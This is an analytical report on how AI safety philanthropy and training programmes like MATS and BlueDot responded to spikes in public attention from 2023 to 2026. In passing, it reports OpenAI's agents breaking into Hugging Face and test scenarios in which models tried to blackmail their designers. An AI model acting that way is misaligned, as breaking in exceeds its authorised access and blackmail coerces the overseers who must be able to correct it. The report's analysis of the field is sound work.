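Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI, began giving long before the public took an interest. *Timeline of AI safety* names him and the investor Peter Thiel as key funders of the field between 2000 and 2012. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, more than in its first four years combined. His wealth affected the amount, because he had pledged in 2020 to tie his minimum giving to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency, but the increase also looks like a response to that year's alarm about AI.

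Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. It named AI risk as a priority in March 2015, two months after the Puerto Rico conference, so it was committed well before the 2023 attention spike but not clearly before the first one.

Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023 but did not rapidly expand its technical grants in response to that year's alarm. It later admitted that it had been slow to see that better models were making technical safety research more valuable. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants there, says it had too few people to assess them and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million over five months. *A Call for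 AI Safety Research*, which announced the offer, cites the steady progress of AI systems and the chance of human-level AI within a decade. The expansion thus came about two years after the spike and, by Open Philanthropy's own account, was a response to the technology.

Some of the largest gifts came without a spike in media attention. In 2021 FLI received cryptocurrency worth $665 million at the time, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received about $20 million from two donors. A boom in cryptocurrency prices explains these gifts better than any news about AI.

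The FTX Future Fund shows how quickly such money can disappear. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a supporter of effective altruism, backed the fund from February 2022. By August it had awarded about $32 million to AI safety projects, including $5 million to the research group Ought and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, and Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud. Many recipients had to return grants from the three months before the bankruptcy, and others lost money they had expected. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after the bankruptcy, so any comparison of funding in 2022 and 2023 reflects both the loss of a large donor and any money that publicity brought in.

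#### Funding that lagged behind the field

In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours republished in January 2025, Todd argued that the field had grown rapidly since ChatGPT but that available funding had not kept pace. More than half of philanthropic funding came from Good Ventures, and some groups received 80 percent of their money from it. Good Ventures had stopped funding several areas, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether AI systems could be conscious. Todd guessed that groups in these areas could get only about a quarter of the available money, and that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as promising as others to get it.

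Todd had just helped recommend grants for Tallinn's fund, which gave away more than $19 million in a round that had planned for $5 million to $15 million. The shortage he described was partly a shortage of money for projects that this one donor had rejected, and some of those rejections may have been sound. Still, the post is good evidence that the 2023 spike brought in people faster than money. The post also raised some money itself. One reader of *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, the same post on another forum, wrote that it had convinced them to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares to donate. Two years of news had not prompted that gift, but a specific request did, as with British disaster appeals.

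Estimates of total funding for the field vary widely. Open Philanthropy estimated that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. But AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund totaled only about $76 million in 2023. One year's growth cannot plausibly explain the gap, so the larger figure must include many more donors and kinds of work.

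### The boom of 2026

The largest grants were much bigger by 2026. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an award to a new research group that combines mathematical theory with experiments and uses AI to speed up both. The grant is about three and a half times what Coefficient Giving spent on all AI safety in 2023. The group will receive $108 million unconditionally and the other $52 million only if it hires well and needs the computing power. Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far, confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

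Resolution gives two reasons for expanding now: AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical problems, and the owners of AI companies are about to become large donors. Neither reason is about public attention, though a group announcing a grant would naturally emphasise its research.

Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems safe even if they work against their operators, has a $36 million grant from the same source. It was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The article appeared on 4 September, four days before Jacob Coxon resigned, so the boom had begun before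 the third spike.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares, and its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of theirs. The company's pledge alone would be worth $75 billion at that valuation. To use two invented fractions as an illustration, if the recipients spent a twentieth of this each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $375 million a year. Even a small share of this money would transform a field of this size.

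Much of the money will go to causes other than alignment research. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, up more than 50 percent (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). In 2026 it raised that year's allocation to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, which it called a "one-off surge" (Coefficient Giving, 2026). It has also promised a malaria charity future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments (Against Malaria Foundation, 2026, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*).

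#### What a fall in AI shares would do

The early donors to alignment research are now also investors in AI. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic in 2021, and FTX bought about $500 million of its shares a year later, which its administrators sold in 2024 to repay creditors. If a donor holds a share s of their wealth in AI companies, gives a fixed percentage of that wealth each year, and AI shares fall by a fraction d, the donor's giving falls by

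s × d.

If AI shares fell 80 percent, a donor with half their wealth in them would give 40 percent less, and a donor with all their wealth in them would give 80 percent less. Adding more donors offers little protection if they all own the same shares. Todd's advice to find funders besides Good Ventures would protect a group from one foundation's change of mind but not from a crash.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely a fall of this size is within two years. One person he consulted relayed a 10 percent estimate from Anthropic's model Claude and thought the true figure was higher. Another suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That is partly right, since donations would then be largest when progress was fastest. But competition or debt can make shares crash while the technology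 keeps improving, and internet shares crashed in 2000 even as the internet kept improving. Researchers who left during a slump would also take years to replace.

Stan also raises a problem of independence, because outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. A group whose donor owns Anthropic shares might hesitate to conclude that Anthropic should stop training new models. It is somewhat reassuring that Tallinn signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause when he already owned part of Anthropic. The pressure will be harder to resist if thousands of employees whose savings are in one company become the field's main donors.

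### Too few people to give the money away

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff find and assess AI safety grants. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving for another funder, expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or about $17 million to $33 million each. In today's prices, each administrator of AIDS programmes at the NIH's infectious disease institute handled roughly $40 million in 1986, the institute's worst year, and $14 million in 1988, as it recovered. Safety grantmakers' workload thus falls between those two levels, and they lack the institute's system of outside reviewers.

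Hazell regularly saw promising proposals fail or wait too long because nobody had time to study them. He says Coefficient Giving paused a call for governance proposals partly so its staff could look for new projects. He spent only twenty minutes on his estimate, and his post aims to recruit people into his own profession. But Favaloro describes the same shortage in technical grants, and Open Philanthropy has admitted to being slow, which supports both accounts.

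When grantmakers are scarce, they tend to make large grants to people they already know. One grant of $160 million takes far less work than 640 grants of $250,000. Small grants can still be valuable. Coefficient Giving's first grant to MATS, now one of the field's largest training programmes, was $250,000 in 2019, when MATS was a students' side project. Resolution will pass some of its money on to other researchers, which may help. But it also promises much higher pay than universities and non-profits, so some of its $160 million may move existing researchers rather than add new ones, the problem Goolsbee found in federal research spending.

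Good projects are also scarce. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* advertises for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", which implies that money is not the donor's main constraint. Companies can offer cheaper support. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service, which cover experiments but not salaries.

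### Research, politics and the press

The most visible new spending after Coxon's resignation was political. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a contest between political action committees (PACs), groups that raise money and spend it on American elections. Leading the Future, which opposes most AI regulation, began with more than $100 million in backing but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. In October, the pro-safety Guardrails Alliance reported $1.65 million in new donations, Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and the Anthropic-backed group Public First gave another $3 million to a committee supporting a candidate known for safety legislation. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the donors.

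Hashim and Irwin attribute Leading the Future's trouble partly to the summer's break-ins and the backlash that followed. Their newsletter, *Transformer*, belongs to a journalism charity that AI safety donors support, so its account may be biased towards the safety groups. Even so, political donors are likely to respond quickly to a spike in attention, because an approaching election gives them a deadline that research donors lack, and a PAC can spend money on advertising within days.

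These sums are small compared with Resolution's grant, although they cover only a few days of announcements. They also compete only partly with research for money, because American foundations are not allowed to contribute to campaigns, while an employee with shares to sell can fund either. Grassroots groups such as Pause AI are harder to assess, since small charities often publish their accounts more than a year late.

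Some AI safety money pays for news coverage. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI safety movement committed $10 million to journalism about AI in October 2026. Grants can therefore lead to media attention as well as result from it, which makes it harder to tell what any later spike caused.

#### Whether the money created the alarm

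Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, calculated in December 2023 that donors linked to effective altruism had given about half a billion dollars to organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She argues that with this money a few billionaires built an industry that promotes fear.

Her total is plausible, since Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's fund and the FTX fund account for about $420 million of it. The timing of some grants also fits her argument. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $4 million in April 2023, a month before the centre published the extinction statement. Donors' money helped organise and spread the alarm, but it was not the only reason for it. The alarm also came from events that donors did not fund, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and Geoffrey Hinton gave up a job at Google to issue his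 warnings.

Open Philanthropy argues that experiments now support a concern that began as theoretical, such as artificial tests in which models tried to blackmail their designers. It also acknowledges supplying too much of the field's money and asks other donors to correct its blind spots. This response is stronger against the criticism that the risk is imaginary than against the criticism that a few people have too much influence over who studies it. New donors are joining, and Coefficient Giving (2025) reports directing more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, across all causes, and more than twice as much in the first part of 2025.

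### Present harms

Other critics worry more about which research loses out than about who pays. In a reply to the 2023 pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that hypothetical future risks distract from harms that AI systems already cause, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. If they are right, a spike in concern about extinction could help alignment research grow by taking resources from research on bias or surveillance.

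Alignment research and work on AI's present harms are unlikely to compete directly for money, because their main donors differ. If Moskovitz and Tuna spent less on AI safety, the money would more likely go to malaria nets or farm animal welfare than to research on bias, and in 2026 they also increased their giving to global health. Work on present harms relies mostly on other foundations. Ten of them, including the MacArthur and Ford foundations, committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest in November 2023, and in 2025 a similar group promised $500 million over five years. The attention of 2023 may have helped both kinds of work, much as British disaster appeals at first increased donations to other charities.

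The total amount of public concern does not seem to be fixed either. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain and found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. The share of ethics papers at the main AI conferences also rose slightly while safety papers multiplied. None of this shows how much money ethics research would have received if the headlines of 2023 had been about bias instead.

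Research topics are more likely to compete inside a single institution with a fixed budget and limited staff. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers cited national security, not extinction risk, as the reason, and made the change in a quiet period between spikes in media attention. But the institute had gained its money and staff during the alarm of 2023, and researchers who study bias lost a possible place to work in the largest public body in the field.

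## Surveys and training records: who entered the field and who stayed

A spike in media attention adds to research capacity only if people take research jobs and stay in them, which grant totals and paper counts do not measure. Surveys and training programme records follow individuals more closely, from their first interest in alignment to their current job.

### What brought people in

In 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list. Respondents worked on AI safety or other catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grantmaker there, reports the results. University groups came first with 25 percent, ahead of the careers charity 80,000 Hours with 20 percent and effective altruism conferences with 12 percent. Eleven percent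 named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, and 4 percent named Bostrom's. The published list includes influences that only five people mentioned, but no newspaper, broadcaster or news event.

Coefficient Giving warns that these answers may be skewed. It ran the survey itself and found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, so the share who named a programme it funds, 60 percent, is probably too high. The answers also mainly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, before the alarm of 2023. Because the survey went to people who were in the field or close to it, it largely missed those who had tried the work and left.

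The 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement is more recent, but it covers how people joined the movement, and many members don't work on AI. Eighteen percent first heard of it from a friend or other personal contact, 16 percent from 80,000 Hours, 13 percent from a book, article or blog post, and about 8 percent from a local or university group. Of the 65 people who named a specific article, three mentioned articles about Sam Bankman-Fried or FTX, and three mentioned a piece in the *New Yorker*. Highly engaged members were somewhat more likely than others to have come through a personal contact or a group.

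News coverage could still matter more than these answers suggest. A student who reads about AI risk in a newspaper and joins a university group a month later will probably credit the group. Influences can also take years to have an effect. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He began safety research on the side in 2022, joined the MATS fellowship in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. If the publicity of 2014 and 2015 drew in many people like him, they would have appeared in the field's records around 2021 and 2022, when new technical groups multiplied. But Hobbhahn is only one example, and the grantmaker chose his story because it ended well.

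The routes into the field have probably changed since then. The grantmaker thinks people now more often discover AI safety directly, whereas before 2023 many came to it through effective altruism. News and videos might therefore account for a larger share in a survey of people who entered after 2023.

### Applications around the two spikes

Media attention affects applications sooner than it affects careers. The table combines figures from 80,000 Hours, which offers free career advice by video or phone, and from the *About us* page of BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs free online courses in AI safety and related subjects.

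| Year | Applications to 80,000 Hours for advice | Advice calls held | People trained by BlueDot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | – |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | – |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 400 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 900 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 3,500 |

Applications to 80,000 Hours rose by 158 percent in 2022, 40 percent in 2023 and 19 percent in 2024. The largest increase, in both number and percentage, came in 2022, which was almost over when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Advertising probably caused much of the growth. The charity's newsletter gained more than 100,000 subscribers in 2022, and the charity spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships from the start of 2023 to mid-2025. It also advised people on many causes besides AI in those years. Applications may have surged briefly in the spring of 2023, which annual totals would not show, but yearly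 growth slowed after the spike in media attention.

BlueDot's growth fits a publicity effect better, since the number of people it trained more than doubled in 2023. According to BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, it began that year with no marketing and relied on word of mouth. But the number trained depends on how many courses it ran as well as on how many people wanted to take them. BlueDot added courses on governance and biosecurity in 2023, and by the end of the year it could launch a course every month instead of every four or five months. The figures are also rough. *Who we are*, which looks ahead to 2024, claims more than 2,000 graduates since 2022 from the AI safety courses alone, but the yearly figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to 1,300.

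MATS pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives completed applications for five cohorts, which would run from about the summer of 2024 to the summer of 2026: 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210. The series starts too late to show any rise in early 2023, but it does show that applications can jump without a spike in public attention. The last cohort attracted 52 percent more applications than the previous summer's, and its deadline was 18 January 2026, eight months before Jacob Coxon resigned. Some of the increase may be due to a shorter application form, which MATS introduced that year and most people finished in one or two hours.

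About a quarter of those applicants had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 returning applicants, so roughly 1,640 were new. The previous four rounds received 4,812 applications, about eight for every returning applicant. The earlier model of a field short of mentors assumed that half of rejected applicants would still be trying a year later. These figures suggest that fewer return to MATS, although some may have applied elsewhere or already found a job.

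#### After September 2026

No figures have turned up from MATS, BlueDot or 80,000 Hours for applications made after Coxon's resignation. MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 cohort on 6 September, a few days before his announcement. Many other programmes had closed winter applications by October, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026).

BlueDot would probably see an effect first, because it starts courses every month. If MATS keeps to last year's timetable, its summer 2027 round will open in mid-December and close in mid-January. Anyone the September coverage brings into that round will have stayed interested for more than three months, so the round will be a better measure of commitment than first-week sign-ups. But the delay also gives other events, such as Anthropic's IPO and new AI models, more time to affect the numbers.

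### One selection round at MATS

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes the summer 2026 round in unusual detail. The cohort had about 120 places and about 100 mentors. Its starting number of applicants is slightly lower than the 2,210 above because MATS removed duplicates.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
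| Could apply to specific mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Received a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the remaining applications. For experimental research, research skills counted for 50 percent of the score, technical skills for 35 percent and soft skills for 15 percent. MATS used these scores to reduce the pool to a size that mentors could review, which removed 1,187 people, more than any other step. Mentors therefore never saw most applicants, and the round's results do not show how many of the 1,187 they would have accepted.

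The mentors ranked 189 people, and MATS put 63 of them on a waiting list. If those 63 were good enough to train, a lack of interest did not limit entry. At 1.2 newcomers each, 100 mentors provide 120 places. Twice as many applicants of the same quality would have produced about 378 ranked people and still only 120 fellows, though the standard of those admitted might have been higher. About 53 more mentors would have made room for the whole waiting list.

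MATS has fewer suitable applicants to spare than its 18 applicants per place suggest. If half as many people of the same quality had applied, mentors would have ranked about 95 of them, and some places might have stayed empty. The rankings probably understate the number of suitable people, because a mentor with one or two places has little reason to rank ten candidates. Still, MATS needs a large pool of applicants to fill its places well, so a long slump in public interest could hurt the program even though a sudden surge would not make it bigger.

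To take on more fellows, MATS may need more money and staff as well as more mentors. For the winter 2027 cohort, it pays each fellow a stipend of $6,400 a month, provides up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects, and covers housing, meals and travel. Each fellow also works with a research manager. MATS has added an autumn cohort, its third each year, which would raise the annual total from 240 places to 360 if each cohort has 120. It announced the new cohort in time for a June deadline, so the September alarm did not prompt the expansion.

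The chance of receiving an offer from MATS also varied by research track, and applicants could choose more than one. Of the 1,683 who chose experimental research, 107 (6.4 percent) received an offer, compared with 17 of the 445 (3.8 percent) who chose policy and strategy. If public alarm draws people towards policy, as the growth of non-technical groups after 2023 suggests, many of them will be less likely to receive an offer than applicants for experimental research.

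Other programmes also turn away most of their applicants. Pivotal, another research fellowship, typically accepts around 3 percent and says that similar programmes accept between 1 and 5 percent. The first run of a three-day workshop for experienced professionals received over 700 applications. *Lateral Workshop applications* says the organisers enlarged it and still lacked room for some of the top candidates. Applications to 80,000 Hours rose in 2024, but it held fewer advising calls, partly because it raised its standard for accepting people. It names staffing as its main obstacle to growth, and its *Half-year update* reports that it had only four advisers at the end of 2025.

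Adding up all these rejections and places would exaggerate both how many people the field loses and how many it gains, because some people apply to or join several programmes. Of 647 people who had taken part in any of nine AI safety fellowships, 139 had done at least one other. A second fellowship may prepare someone well for a difficult job, but it uses a place that could have gone to someone new.

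An increase in applicants may also lower their average quality. 80,000 Hours surveyed employers and found that its job board was sending them more low-quality candidates than in 2024, although the employers' overall satisfaction had not changed. It also reviewed its advertising, concluded that the ads were not bringing in promising people cheaply enough, and cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. Advertising differs from news coverage, but both reach many people who have no particular preparation for the work.

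### How many stay

In August 2026 MATS said that 75 percent of alumni who graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. In January it had put the share of all alumni at about 80 percent. The difference could mean that people left the field, or just that MATS rounded differently or changed whom it counted. LASR Labs, a London programme, claims 90 percent for its alumni.

These are high figures for a field with so few permanent posts, but they are not five-year retention rates. MATS began in late 2021 and has grown since, so many of its alumni finished recently. Suppose the average graduate finished two years ago. If all of them had entered the field and the same share had left each year, that share would be

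1 − √0.75 ≈ 13 percent,

and about 49 percent would remain after five years. If a quarter never entered the field and nobody has left since, 75 percent would remain after five years. The published figure fits both cases, which have very different consequences for lasting growth. MATS could distinguish them by publishing the share for each cohort separately.

The first months after the programme are also weak evidence about retention, because MATS pays many fellows to continue. About three quarters receive a funded extension of six to twelve months, so someone who finished the main programme in August 2025 could have been on a MATS stipend until August 2026. In an earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 49 percent of respondents were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. The total of 78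 percent is close to the later figures, but people without an employer are much more vulnerable when a grant ends.

Self-reporting adds another problem. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered a survey that MATS describes as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful people. The results by cohort show about 95 percent of respondents at AI safety organisations, while MATS's summary of the same survey gives a range of 50 to 80 percent or more. Neither figure is a sound basis for a retention rate. The survey is more useful as a record of what alumni thought they had gained. Thirty-two named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what a field can do, but a stronger CV may only help one candidate get a job that an equally able person would otherwise have taken.

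#### The missing comparison

These figures don't measure how many alumni would have entered the field without the training. People who apply to an alignment fellowship already want to work on alignment, and mentors choose those most likely to succeed. The 63 people on the MATS waiting list would make a reasonable comparison group, because mentors thought well of them too, but MATS has published no such comparison. If 75 percent of fellows and a hypothetical 60 percent of the waiting list were in the field two years later, the programme's effect would be 15 percentage points. In a group of 126 fellows, the programme would then account for about 19 of the 95 who were in the field.

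BlueDot has tried to estimate how many people its 2022 alignment course brought into the field. By the time of a 2024 survey, 123 of the people who took the course, or 37 percent, were working roughly full-time on AI safety, including 18 who already were when it started. From their survey answers and the career plans they wrote in 2022, BlueDot estimated that 20 would not be in the field without the course. It thought it had helped the other 85 find good opportunities sooner or do better work. BlueDot depends on donations and so has a reason to overstate its effect, yet it credits the course with bringing in only about a sixth of the 123.

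If most people who enter the field after a spike in media attention would have entered within a year or two anyway, the spike brings their entry forward, much as some disaster appeals bring donations forward. An earlier start can still be valuable when AI is changing quickly, but it does not produce a lasting increase in the number of researchers.

#### Trainees who join AI companies

Alumni who join AI companies are hard to classify. Many work on safety teams, and some may later train others, since companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI supply some of the mentors for MATS. But a company can move a safety researcher to a commercial project, and a retention figure based only on employer would not show the move.

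According to MATS's own career data, eight alumni work on safety for every one who works on making AI more capable. If that ratio still held when 75 percent were in safety, about 9 percent would be in capabilities. A rough tally of the nine fellowships put a smaller share, about 4.5 percent, at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Such counts require judging what people work on from their job titles, and the people who made the tally made those judgments quickly.

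Defenders of these programmes argue that even a much worse split of alumni between safety and capabilities would be acceptable. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 people to each side. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. This argument assumes that the ratio is what matters. If 500 more capabilities researchers bring dangerous systems forward by several months, every safety researcher has less time, and the better ratio may not make up for it. This objection is much weaker when eight alumni enter safety for every one who enters capabilities, although it would become stronger if the most able alumni went into capabilities.

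### A record that would settle the matter

The missing record would follow whole cohorts of applicants, including those rejected, for five years and include what brought each person in. Programmes could ask on the application form what first interested people in AI safety, when that was, what made them apply now and what they would otherwise do next. People remember these details better in the month they apply than in a survey three years later. Each year, the record would be updated with whether each person was still in the field, who paid them and whether they supervised anyone. Public career profiles would help trace those who no longer answer emails.

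The groups would have to be large enough. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two retention rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If 60 percent of those who came because of the news stayed for five years, compared with 75 percent of the others, n is about 150. One MATS cohort is too small for this. If a fifth of its 120 fellows had come because of the news, that would be 24 people, and MATS would need seven cohorts, or more than two years of admissions. Applicants are far more numerous. A fifth of 2,203 is about 440, enough to detect a difference between 10 and 17 percent in the share who are working in the field five years later.

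Even then, the tags would depend on what people say about their own motives, so the record should cover application rounds before and after a spike. If the later rounds had produced no more entries after five years than the earlier ones, the news would probably have changed what people wrote on the form more than what they did. Part of this record could still be reconstructed for people who entered in 2023, using old application forms and career profiles, and their five-year results would be available in 2028. Results for people who apply to MATS this winter would come in early 2032.
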